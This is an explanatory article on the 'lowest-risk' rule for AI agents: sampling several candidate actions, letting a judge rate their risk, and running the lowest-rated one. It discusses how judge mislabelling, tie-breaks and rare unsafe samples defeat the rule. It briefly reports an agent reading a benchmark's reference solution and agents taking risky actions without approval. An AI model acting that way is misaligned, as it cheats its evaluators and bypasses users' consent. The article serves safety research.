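# Choosing the lowest-risk action from sampled candidates: how the rule works and how it fails

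## What the lowest-risk rule does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or a similar model, acts on a computer or a machine. It runs commands, edits files or moves a robot arm, reads the result and goes on to the next step. These models produce their output by random sampling, so a model may propose quite different actions in the same situation. The lowest-risk rule uses this variation for safety. The agent samples several possible actions before carrying out any of them, a judge rates how risky each one is, and the agent carries out the one rated least risky.

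A candidate is an action or plan that the agent has sampled but not yet carried out, and the generator is the model that proposes it. The judge is the model or program that assesses the candidate's risk. The risk label is the judge's rating of one candidate, which may be a word (low, medium, high) or a number, and the parser is the code that extracts the label from the judge's output. True risk is the probability of harm, or the expected amount of harm, if the agent carries out the candidate. The rule uses only the labels because nobody can observe true risk when the agent chooses.

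### The procedure

1. Draw n candidates a₁, …, aₙ from the generator, all from the same task description and history.
2. Send each candidate to the judge and collect the text that comes back.
3. Parse each text into a risk label rᵢ on an ordered scale.
4. Find the lowest label, m = min(r₁, …, rₙ).
5. If several candidates carry the label m, pick one of them by a tie-break.
6. Carry out that candidate and discard the rest.

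On a long task the agent repeats all of this at every step, with the result of the last action added to the history.

The algorithm leaves several choices to the implementer, including the number of candidates, n. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma et al., 2026) samples four or eight terminal commands per step, while some work on simulated robots samples a hundred actions. The implementer also chooses the label scale. *AgentTrust* (2026), a safety checker for agents' tool calls, prompts its judge for one of five levels from "none" to "critical". The robot-control method in *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) asks its verifier for a yes or no several times per action, then averages the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, to get a finer score than a single answer would give.

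How often the rule needs a tie-break depends on the risk scale. With three labels and five candidates, at least two candidates must share a label, and in routine work most of them will probably be labelled "low". The agent could then pick one of the tied candidates at random, take the first one drawn or take the most useful. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, breaks ties in favor of the earliest candidate.

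An implementer must also decide what happens when the judge's text contains no readable label and when every candidate looks bad. If there is no readable label, the parser can default to counting the candidate as high risk, counting it as low risk, dropping it, or asking again. If every candidate looks bad, the agent still carries one out under the pure form of the rule, but an implementer can instead let it abstain. The safety-first variant in the robot study just mentioned takes no action if the verifier predicts a violation for every candidate. On recorded decisions, that happened 268 times with five candidates, 68 times with ten, 3 times with thirty and never with fifty or more.

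### Five plans for freeing disk space

The following example and its numbers are invented. A user asks an agent to free space on a full disk, and the generator proposes five plans. Usefulness ranges from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Risk label | True chance of harm | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List large files only | low | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| B. Delete old temporary files | low | 1% | 0.8 |
| C. Compress logs and delete the originals | medium | 2% | 0.7 |
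| D. "Run the cleanup script" | low | 15% | 0.9 |
| E. Delete old backups | high | 40% | 1.0 |

An agent that picked one of the five at random would do harm 11.6% of the time, the average of the third column. The lowest-risk rule eliminates C and E and leaves A, B and D tied at "low". If the agent breaks the tie at random, the chance of harm is (0.1 + 1 + 15) / 3, or 5.4%. So the rule cuts the risk by more than half here, even though the judge has made a serious mistake about D, perhaps because it saw the script's name and not its contents. D accounts for 15 of the 16.1 points in that sum. Without D, a random choice between A and B would do harm about 0.55% of the time.

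How the agent breaks ties and how it treats unreadable labels matter as much as taking the minimum. If it breaks ties by usefulness, it always runs D and does harm in 15% of cases, which is worse than picking at random from all five plans. If it takes the earliest candidate, and the generator drew the plans in the order of the table, it runs A and does harm in 0.1% of cases. If the judge's text about E is garbled and the parser counts it as low risk, a random tie-break among A, B, D and E does harm in 14.0% of cases.

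### Best-of-n

The lowest-risk rule is a special case of best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as drawing n independent samples from the base model, computing a reward for each and returning the sample with the highest reward. If the reward is the negative of a numerical risk label, this procedure returns the candidate with the lowest risk label. The paper also distinguishes the proxy reward, which a program can compute, from the true reward, which is the quality people want. The risk label is likewise a proxy for true risk, so the lowest-risk rule has the same problems, including the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option to have been scored too favourably.

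Best-of-n spread as a way of getting better answers. An early and much-cited use is *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering model that browses the web. Its developers, who also called the method rejection sampling, had the model produce 64 answers to a question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred the answers chosen this way to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. Others use different scorers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the reward may track human preference, or correctness in mathematics and coding.

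*WebGPT* offers hindsight as one possible reason best-of-n worked so well, since the model could visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found. When an agent is about to delete files, its judge has to rate each candidate before anything has happened, using only the wording of the action and the history so far. Good results from best-of-n on finished answers are therefore weak evidence about how well it works on pending actions.

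### Safety critics in reinforcement learning

Choosing among sampled actions is older than language-model agents. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces it to reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), where researchers sampled a handful of actions because there were too many to enumerate. They looked for the action with the highest value. In related work, researchers looked for the safest action using a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the probability of later failure from the current state and a proposed action.

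Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define the critic by a recursion:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure (for example, the robot has fallen) and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant failures count for less. The estimated risk is 1 in a failed state and the discounted future risk in any other state, so it includes later failures as well as immediate ones.

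When Srinivasan and colleagues train a robot on a new task, it samples k actions, and a critic predicts each one's chance of failure. The robot discards the actions whose predicted chance exceeds a threshold and samples one of the rest, favouring those its original policy found likely. If none passes, it follows the lowest-risk rule and takes the action with the lowest predicted chance of failure. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions typically steadied the robot, but that they limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode. In an earlier practice phase, where failures were tolerable, the robot instead chose actions just under the threshold, so that the critic would learn where the boundary lay. A simulated four-legged robot trained with this method fell about 5% of the time while learning to run faster, and one trained without the critic fell about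 three times as often. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lowest-risk rule.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) comes even closer to the lowest-risk rule. In the algorithm as described, the agent draws actions until one has a predicted risk at or below a threshold ε, then executes it. In practice, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk among those that pass the threshold, or among all 100 if none passes. Either way it takes the lowest-risk action of the 100, because any action that passes has a lower predicted risk than any that fails. The threshold therefore doesn't affect which action the agent takes at that step, and the procedure is the lowest-risk rule with n = 100.

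Unlike an ordinary judge, the critic used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues is trained to overestimate risk, which matters when a rule picks the action with the lowest estimate. Training pushes risk estimates up for actions the current policy would take and down for actions in the recorded data, so an action with little evidence behind it tends to look dangerous. A language model prompted for a risk label may not err in the same direction. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods across five simulated tasks, but their method also limits how far the policy may change at each update, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the selection step.

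The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) takes the most valuable action among those under a risk threshold. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, so it always has a defined action to take. This fallback makes sense for a robot in mid-stride, which may fall if it does nothing, but a software agent that encounters a full disk can usually stop and wait.

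### Ranking and accepting

When the agent ranks candidates by risk, it always selects one, and whether it selects a given candidate depends on what else the generator happened to draw. If it instead accepts candidates by comparing each one with a fixed risk level, the other candidates don't affect the result, and none or several may pass.

On the five disk-space plans, a threshold rule that accepts only "low" leaves A, B and D, the same three plans that tie under the lowest-risk rule. Both rules need another criterion to choose among them. The rules differ when no candidate is labelled low. If the generator had proposed only C and E, the lowest-risk rule would run C, while the threshold rule would run nothing. If the generator had proposed five variants of E, all labelled high, the lowest-risk rule would still run one of them and delete the backups.

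The lowest-risk rule also differs from a threshold in that it uses only the order of the judge's labels. If the judge overstated every risk tenfold, the rule would make the same choice, but a threshold would reject candidates it used to accept. A threshold does let the operator set how much risk is acceptable. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with two lava pits between the start and the goal. The agent took the long way round the pits when the permitted chance of failure was 0.05, and went straight between them when it was 0.2. The lowest-risk rule has no such setting, although sampling more candidates will tend to lower the winning label.

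### Agent systems that come near the rule

Most published agent systems differ from the pure rule in what they score or in requiring a candidate to meet a threshold, so their results are only indirect evidence about the pure rule.

Like the rule, Kang and colleagues always execute one of the sampled commands, but they use a verifier to find the command that best advances the task. Bhandari and colleagues use the same criterion in their turn-level version of best-of-n. The agent in *Think Twice, Act Once* also executes its top-scoring candidate, but it uses the averaged yes-or-no verdict instead of a risk label. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a language model rank candidates on safety and effectiveness together, and execution halts if every candidate breaks the system's safety constraints.

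Other systems use risk scores to decide which actions are acceptable. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose any candidate under a risk threshold and has it propose new ones if none qualify. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) ranks candidates with a score and filters them with a separate shield. The judge in *AgentTrust* evaluates a single action and returns allow, warn, block or review, so it does not choose among candidates.

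*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also considers one action at a time. Its method checks each action against a risk budget shared across the whole task and tries another if the check fails. After a set number of failed retries, such as three, it uses a fixed safe response. The multiple samples it draws are possible outcomes of the same action, used to estimate how bad that action's worst cases are.

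## Sampling the candidate actions

The judge can only choose among the candidates it receives. If all five candidates would delete the user's backups, even a perfect judge will choose an action that deletes them. The lowest-risk rule therefore depends first on how often the generator's samples include a safe candidate.

### The chance of drawing a safe candidate

Let s be the probability that a single draw is safe in a given situation, where "safe" means that its true risk is low enough for the user to accept. All n independent draws are unsafe with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is safe is

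1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Researchers use the same formula for the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts, and they often call this chance coverage.

Suppose the generator proposes each of the five disk-space plans with equal probability and the user accepts a 1% chance of harm. Plans A and B are then safe, s is 40%, and five draws include at least one of them 92% of the time. Now suppose the user's message mentions old backups, and the generator proposes A or B only 2% of the time. Five draws then include a safe plan about 10% of the time, and eight draws about 15%. The agent would need 35 draws for a 50% chance of getting a safe plan and 114 for a 90% chance.

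Averages over tasks hide situations like this one. Suppose s is 99% in nine situations and 2% in a tenth. The average s is 89%, and putting that average into the formula with eight draws gives a chance of less than one in ten million that the agent lacks a safe candidate. In fact, the agent lacks one 85% of the time in the tenth situation, or 8.5% of the time overall. Because extra draws help less and less as s rises, applying the formula to an average never understates coverage and usually overstates it.

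*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of missing falls exponentially with n in any one situation, but can fall much more slowly when averaged over many situations, because the few with a tiny s come to account for nearly all the misses. If s is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average chance of missing is 1/(n + 1), or 11% with eight draws and 6% with sixteen. In a situation where s = 50%, the chance of missing with eight draws is only 0.4%. More generally, if the density of situations near s = 0 is proportional to s^(b − 1), the average miss rate falls in proportion to n^(−b). Doubling n to remove the last failures therefore mostly adds candidates in situations where a miss was already unlikely.

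### Why candidates resemble one another

Separate samples from the same model and prompt are statistically independent, but they can still be very similar because they come from one probability distribution, which depends on the shared task description and history. If something in that history leads the model to misread the task, most of the samples will probably contain the same mistake. In the formula, s is then low, and drawing a few more samples helps little.

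Bhandari and colleagues describe an agent that was repairing a Python package when one of the package's tests failed. In all eight candidates, the agent wrongly called the failure unrelated to the repair. Five candidates rechecked things that already worked, while three looked into the failing code. The selector, the model that picks a candidate in their system, chose one of those three, and the attempt eventually passed. Although the candidates shared a wrong explanation, their actions differed enough for the selector to find a useful one. Sampling may not help an agent that has misunderstood which files the user wants to keep, since every plan it draws could delete them.

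Temperature, a sampling setting, controls how often the model picks less likely tokens (words or pieces of words). At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so eight draws are effectively identical. A higher temperature adds variety among tokens, but Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *DORA Explorer* that this isn't the same as variety among whole actions, and that agents still repeat themselves. For example, a model might word its explanation in eight different ways and issue the same command each time.

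Another setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Bhandari and colleagues used p = 0.95. If the only safe action begins with a token outside that set, drawing more samples will not produce it.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple measure of variety. If nᵤ of the n draws carry out action u, then

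disagreement = 1 − Σᵤ nᵤ(nᵤ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Disagreement is the chance that two draws picked at random are different actions, counting two wordings of the same command as one action. If eight draws propose plan B five times, D twice and A once, the disagreement is 1 − 22/56, or about 0.61. Disagreement doesn't measure safety, since eight different commands that each delete the backups have a disagreement of 1.

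Sampled actions sometimes vary very little. In an experiment in *Align While Search* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, searched households for an object. The room layout and the target's location changed from run to run, yet the number of distinct action sequences was only 21% of the number of runs. Further training on expert examples did not eliminate the repetition. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports an even narrower spread in robot control. With four candidates per decision, the variance among candidates for the same decision was less than 0.5% of the variance across all decisions. This held under all four combinations of sampler settings, each tried on about 190 decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether a wider spread would have improved the robot's control.

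### Widening the set

If the settings don't help, an implementer can change the prompt between draws. *PathWise* (2026), a system in which language models design problem-solving heuristics, inserts random phrases that encourage exploration, more often early in the search. An implementer can also draw candidates one after another instead of in parallel. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) found that sequential sampling preserved more variety during training on puzzles and simple agent tasks. But if the model can see its earlier candidates, the draws are no longer independent, so the coverage formula doesn't apply.

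Gurjar and colleagues change how the agent picks an action without changing the model. Their method generates several actions, scores each by the probability the model assigns to the whole action, and samples one with an adjustable preference for exploration. In the TextWorld text games, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31% to 45.5%.

All of this work is meant to improve exploration or find better solutions. We can't tell from it whether the extra candidates are safer, and more variety can just as easily add a dangerous plan that the judge then has to recognise.

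Kang and colleagues remove exact duplicates before judging, and if only one distinct candidate remains, the agent runs it without consulting the judge. Under the pure lowest-risk rule, this shortcut doesn't affect which action is chosen, because there is only one candidate. An agent that can abstain would still need the judge's label to decide whether to act.

Kang and colleagues' experiments also offer indirect evidence on coverage. The candidate commands were not labelled good or bad, so they paired a 9-billion-parameter generator with a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured how many tasks the agent completed. Success on 98 terminal tasks rose from 50.0% to 64.6% with four candidates and 68.0% with eight, so the small generator had been producing better commands than the ones it usually ran. When the generator judged its own candidates in the same format, success was 49.3% with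 four and 51.0% with eight, so extra candidates helped little without a judge that could tell them apart. These results concern coverage of useful actions, and Kang and colleagues state that they do not establish that the commands are safe.

### Choosing each action or choosing a finished attempt

The lowest-risk rule chooses among candidate actions at every turn, before the agent runs any of them. Bhandari and colleagues call this turn-level best-of-n. In trajectory-level best-of-n, the agent makes several complete attempts at the task, and the judge compares their trajectories to keep the best. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results in one attempt.

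The trajectory-level judge can see the outcome of each attempt before choosing, but each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. A benchmark can supply eight identical virtual machines, whereas a user normally has one laptop with one set of files. Running the attempts one after another doesn't help unless the agent can restore the original state between them, and some actions can't be undone. For example, if seven rejected attempts each emailed a customer, rejecting them wouldn't unsend the emails. Tree search also requires restoring the environment, because the agent goes back to an earlier state to try another branch.

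When actions are irreversible or the user's machine is the only environment, an agent has to choose before it acts. But a judge that evaluates one step at a time may miss risk that builds up over many steps.

One advantage of turn-level selection is that avoiding a bad command improves the situation the agent faces next. Kang and colleagues compared it with choosing among complete attempts, using the same small generator for both. With eight candidates per step and a judge trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 57.1% of tasks in a single environment. Picking the best of five complete attempts gave the same success rate but used about three times as many tokens and required five environments. Combining the trained judge with three complete attempts raised the rate to 66.3%, but this is possible only where the environment can be copied or reset.

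### Turn-level selection on terminal tasks

Bhandari and colleagues show that the improvement over the generator acting alone is proportional to the average of g − ε over the situations the agent meets. Here g, the gain from sampling, is how much better the best candidate in the set is than a single random draw, on average, and ε, the loss from selection, is how much worse the selected candidate is than the best one. They focus on task success, but the result holds for any bounded reward, including one that subtracts points for harm.

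For the five disk-space plans, g, the gap in risk between a random plan and the safest one, is 11.5 percentage points. Under the lowest-risk rule with random tie-breaking, ε is 5.3 points, so the agent does about 6 points better than choosing a plan at random. With ties broken by usefulness, ε is 14.9 points, which is more than g, so the agent does worse than choosing at random.

The experiment ran each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times. The generators were K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, and the selectors were Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both more capable than either generator. At each turn the selector received the full history and all the candidate actions, but not the generator's private reasoning, and picked the action it judged most likely to make progress on the task.

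The pass rates below combine the results for both selectors, and the token ranges cover both. Token counts include tokens written by the generator and the selector, and are given relative to the same generator working alone.

| Generator | Candidates per turn | Pass rate | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 1× |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 3.6–3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 5.6–6.3× |
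| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 5.2–5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 8.2–8.7× |

Two candidates per turn did about as well as one. Going from four to eight helped the weaker generator but had no clear effect on the stronger one, whose drop from 77.9% to 76.7% is small enough to be chance. The selector also reduced different kinds of failure in the two generators. With eight candidates, K2-Horizon ran out of context in 0.1% of attempts, down from 4.2% without the selector, and Qwen3.6 submitted wrong solutions in 34.6%, down from 44.9%.

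An attempt could fail even when the set contained good candidates. In a data-merging task that the baseline passed in all four runs, six of the eight candidates used the key names the task had specified. Kimi-K3 picked one of the other two because that candidate also ran its script immediately, and the attempt failed.

The study contains a little evidence about safety. A language model read 360 trajectories from 36 of the harder tasks and flagged those in which the agent took risky actions without explicit approval. With selection, the flagged share rose one point from 3% for K2-Horizon and fell seven points from 10% for Qwen3.6. Neither change was marked as statistically significant. With only 36 baseline trajectories per generator, 3% is one trajectory and 10% is three or four.

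The lowest-risk rule may also behave differently from this selector. The selector favoured commands that edited files or ran tests over commands that only read, and it favoured long responses that chained several commands together. A judge looking for the lowest risk would probably do the reverse, since reading a file is one of the safest things an agent can do. On one ambiguous task, the selector chose actions that downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the reference solution, because it was selecting for progress. Such cheating was rare, and it was no more common with selection than without it.

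### What the extra candidates cost

K2-Horizon generated 72,000 tokens per attempt on its own and about 196,000 with four candidates per turn. The increase was 2.7-fold rather than fourfold because its attempts shortened from about 70 turns to 41. The lowest-risk rule may use more tokens than these figures suggest, because selecting for caution could lengthen attempts, whereas selecting for progress tends to shorten them.

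The number of tokens the judge adds depends heavily on how it evaluates the candidates. With eight candidates per step, Kang and colleagues measured about 600 tokens of judge output per run when the judge saw all the candidates together, 7,000 when it scored them separately and 126,000 when it compared them in pairs. Sampling several candidates also slows the agent, which has to wait for the slowest candidate and then for the verdict. In the terminal experiment, Qwen3.6 hit the eight-hour time limit in 2.0% of attempts alone and in 4.4% with eight candidates.

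Bhandari and colleagues suggest sampling several candidates at only a few turns. For safety, the natural turns would be those where the agent is about to delete, send or overwrite something. The agent would then need a reliable way to identify these turns.

### Unsafe actions that a few samples miss

The coverage formula also applies to unsafe candidates. If the generator proposes a disastrous command once in a thousand draws, a developer who tests that situation five times has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. An agent that draws eight candidates at each of 35 turns makes 280 draws per task. If the same odds held at every turn, the command would appear at least once in 24% of tasks, and the judge would have to rank another candidate as safer each time it appeared.

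Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching for such cases instead of waiting for them to appear. Their system, BOA, explores the trajectories that an agent could produce under its actual sampling settings, leaving out those far less likely than a typical trajectory of the same length. It extends a response four tokens at a time and has a judge rate the partial results. At first it spreads out over many openings, and later it follows the branches that look most likely to turn unsafe. When a branch contains a valid tool call, the environment executes it and the search continues from the result. The output is a safety score:

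S = total probability of the safe trajectories / total probability of all trajectories within the likelihood limit

Lin and colleagues ran four older open models on 72 prompts from a safety benchmark and compared BOA with the benchmark's usual method, a single run in which the model always takes the most likely token. BOA found unsafe trajectories on prompts where the single run had been judged safe. On the prompts where all four models had looked safe, Llama-3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88. For these experiments, they describe the score as the fraction of explored trajectories judged safe. Because the search is designed to find unsafe trajectories, a score of 0.88 doesn't mean a 12% chance of harm in use.

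They did not measure how much a few random samples would have missed, so the case against small samples depends on arithmetic like that above. BOA took two to six minutes per prompt, which is too slow to run at every step of a working agent but acceptable in testing. A developer could use it to collect rare, dangerous candidates and check what risk labels the judge gives them.

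## Asking for a risk label and parsing it

The lowest-risk rule needs values it can rank, but a language-model judge produces text. So the implementer has to write a prompt that asks for a risk label and a parser that extracts it. The implementer also has to decide what the agent does when labels are equal or missing.

### From prompt to number

*AgentTrust* includes the full prompt for its judge, which evaluates one action per call. The prompt supplies the action's type, the tool, a description, the parameters and the raw content, such as a shell command. It asks about five dimensions of risk: data exposure, system impact, credential risk (danger to passwords and keys), scope creep (doing more than the task requires) and reversibility. The first four take a word from "none" to "critical", and reversibility runs from "easy" to "impossible". The judge answers in JSON, a text format made of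 named fields. For plan B, which deletes old temporary files, the answer might be:

```
{
  "risk_level": "low",
  "verdict": "allow",
  "confidence": 0.8,
  "reasoning": "Removes only old temporary files.",
  "risk_dimensions": {
    "data_exposure": "none",
    "system_impact": "low",
    "credential_risk": "none",
    "scope_creep": "none",
    "reversibility": "hard"
  }
}
```

The lowest-risk rule would use only the first field. It would treat a "low" with confidence 0.3 exactly like a "low" with confidence 0.95.

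The parser needs an explicit table to convert the word to a rank, for example none = 0, low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 and critical = 4. A program that sorts the words as plain text puts "critical" first alphabetically, so taking the minimum would select the most dangerous candidate. The words also don't mean the same thing in every system. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to label proposed steps as critical, exploratory or noisy, where "critical" means a step that is necessary for the task.

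*AgentTrust*'s prompt has no rule for combining the five ratings into one risk level, so the judge has to decide how to do it. The output format also puts the risk level before the reasoning and the ratings. A language model writes from left to right, so the label can't draw on anything that follows it, although a model that reasons privately before answering may already have considered the dimensions it rates. Kang and colleagues instead put the reasoning first in all three of their judge's formats.

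An implementer can also have code combine the ratings, and the formula can change which plan is chosen. Suppose plan E, which deletes old backups, scores 0, 3, 0, 2 and 4 on the five dimensions, with 4 meaning impossible to reverse. Another plan scores 2 on all five. A rule that picks the lowest average chooses E, because its average is 1.8 and the other plan's is 2.0. A rule that compares each plan's worst rating chooses the other plan, because E's worst rating is 4. *AgentTrust* takes the more severe label when it merges the judge's label with the one from its hand-written rules.

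The rubric for labeling *AgentTrust*'s test cases is stricter about reversibility. An action that can't be undone without outside help, such as backups, has at least "high" risk. Applied strictly, this rule would move plan B from "low" to "high", since deleted temporary files can't be restored without such help either.

Kang and colleagues shorten long candidates in the judge's prompt and instruct the judge to treat them as complete. That is reasonable when the judge rates progress, but a risk judge needs the full text because the hidden part may contain a destructive command.

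### Ties

*AgentTrust* prompts the judge to flag only genuinely risky actions and lists routine development work as safe. These instructions help a filter avoid false alarms, but under the lowest-risk rule they also make more candidates tie at the lowest risk level.

Suppose the judge uses low, medium and high, and labels 70% of candidates low. The chance that five independent draws include at least two lows is

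1 − 0.3⁵ − 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.97

On average, the judge labels 3.5 of the five candidates low-risk. When three or four get that label, the judge eliminates only one or two candidates, and the tie-break chooses among the rest.

In the running example, breaking ties by usefulness selects D, the mislabelled plan. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably common. Actions that free more space tend to change more files, so this tie-break will often favour the actions that do the most damage if the judge has mislabelled them.

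Breaking the tie by taking the first-listed plan picks A only because the table starts with A. Independent draws come in random order, so over many runs A, B and D are equally likely to be the first of the tied plans, which gives the same odds as choosing among them at random. The two methods differ only if something has sorted the candidates, such as code that puts the shortest command first.

A safer tie-break would use more information about risk. For example, if the judge has rated reversibility separately, the agent could pick the tied candidate that is easiest to undo, which would be A because listing files changes nothing.

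Asking for a number instead of a word doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. The top-scoring answer tied with at least one other on 99% of prompts. If the judge had spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, there would have been a tie for the top score on only about 10% of prompts. So the ties came mostly from the judge giving similar answers the same few scores.

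Landesberg broke ties at random, and selection by the judge then achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have. The reference labels tied on only 16% of pairs, so most of the judge's ties were between answers with different reference labels. These were chat answers, and a risk judge might tie more or less often.

### Finer scales and averaged labels

Adding levels to the scale helps only if the judge uses them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings of answers clustered near the top of the scale and often tied. The equivalent for a risk judge would be labeling many of the candidates "low".

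Extra levels also create boundaries that are hard to place. *AgentTrust*'s hand-written rules disagreed with its test labels about risk level in 73 cases, and about 35 of those were between "high" and "critical", a distinction its developer calls subjective even for humans. That boundary rarely affects the lowest-risk rule, because there is usually a safer candidate. An implementer who wants fewer ties should add levels at the low end of the scale.

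Another approach gets a finer score from the same labels. Before a language model writes a label, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to each label. A parser that reads only the written label loses these probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two different distributions can produce the same most likely score, and proposes using the expected value instead:

expected risk = Σ rank(label) × P(label)

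Suppose low, medium and high have ranks 1, 2 and 3. The judge gives plan B a 90% probability of "low" and 10% of "medium", and gives plan D 60% "low", 30% "medium" and 10% "high". The most likely label is "low" for both, but their expected risks are 1.1 and 1.5, so the agent chooses B. If the judge had instead given D 95% "low" and 5% "medium", D's expected risk would have been 1.05 and the agent would have chosen D. Expected risk accounts for uncertainty that the most likely label leaves out, but it doesn't help when the judge gives a high probability to the wrong label.

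Averaging also makes the spacing between labels matter. Suppose the judge gives one plan a 100% chance of being medium risk, and another a 70% chance of being low and a 30% chance of being high. With ranks of 1, 2 and 3, their expected risks are 2 and 1.6, so the agent runs the second plan. If the implementer counts "high" as 10 instead, the second plan's expected risk rises to 3.7 and the agent runs the first. The pure rule needs only the order of the labels, but it would always pick the second plan because that plan's most likely label is "low".

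Kwok, Li and colleagues tested averaging on agents' completed attempts at terminal tasks in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026). Standard whole-number scores produced ties in 27% of cases. In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the successful attempt, the agent checked its output against the original query on the real database, but in the failed attempt it did not. The judge reliably detected this difference but described it in hedged language, and rounding to a whole number can erase such small differences.

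Kwok and colleagues measured how often the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score token to 77.5% with twenty. Repeating the evaluation sixteen times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%, and combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone. These improvements are modest, and the judge was scoring finished attempts, which showed what each command had done.

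Some model providers don't release token probabilities, but an implementer can instead sample the judge several times and average its answers. These answers vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* sampled ten ratings per response and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. More answers don't always lead to better choices, though. When Kang and colleagues sampled five responses per comparison instead of one, the judge produced five times as much output and task success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. The drop may be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

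### One candidate, a pair or the whole list

The methods so far mostly concern pointwise judging, in which the judge receives one candidate per call and labels it. In pairwise judging, it receives two candidates and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it receives the whole set and picks one.

Kang and colleagues compared the three formats using their 9-billion-parameter model as both generator and judge. The model judged the commands on progress rather than risk. Without a judge, it completed 50.0% of tasks.

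| Format | Judge calls for eight candidates | Success, four candidates | Success, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| Pairwise | 28 for every pair; 22–25 as run | 54.4% | 54.8% |

Pairwise judging did best, but the evidence is weak. With eight candidates, it beat using no judge by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +10.2). The differences between formats were smaller. The choice of judge made a much larger difference, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.0% came from the listwise format, the worst of the three for the small model.

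In each pairwise comparison, the judge scores both candidates from 1 to 10 and names a winner or a tie. The comparison then gets the weight

w = max(|s_A − s_B| / 9, 0.1)

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Each candidate's final score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A win by nine points therefore counts ten times as much as a win with equal scores.

With eight candidates, Kang and colleagues skip some of the 28 possible pairs by using a tournament that Kwok and colleagues designed. The judge first compares each candidate with its neighbours in a random circle, then compares the best four with each other and with all of the remaining four. This skips most comparisons between two weak candidates. It saves only three to six calls here, but the saving grows quickly with larger sets.

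The judge can also answer with a single letter, without giving reasons. With eight candidates, this raised the small model's success from 54.8% to 56.1% and cut total token use by 21%. With four candidates, success fell from 54.4% to 52.7%. These results don't show whether leaving out the reasoning makes the judge better or worse.

Pairwise comparison can also distinguish between candidates that receive the same score. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Selection achieved 21% of the possible improvement with separate scores and 61% with direct comparison. When the separate scores tied but the reference labels ranked one answer higher, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. Some pairs included a deliberately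 bad answer, so the overall results are better than they would be on similar candidates.

The advantage did not carry over reliably to larger sets. In a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and counted tokens, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

Another drawback of pairwise and listwise judging for the lowest-risk rule is that they only compare candidates with each other. An agent that can abstain also needs to know whether the winner is safe enough, which a pointwise label is at least meant to measure. An implementer could label every candidate separately and compare only the tied ones in pairs. In the running example, this would take five pointwise calls and three comparisons among A, B and D.

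### Order effects

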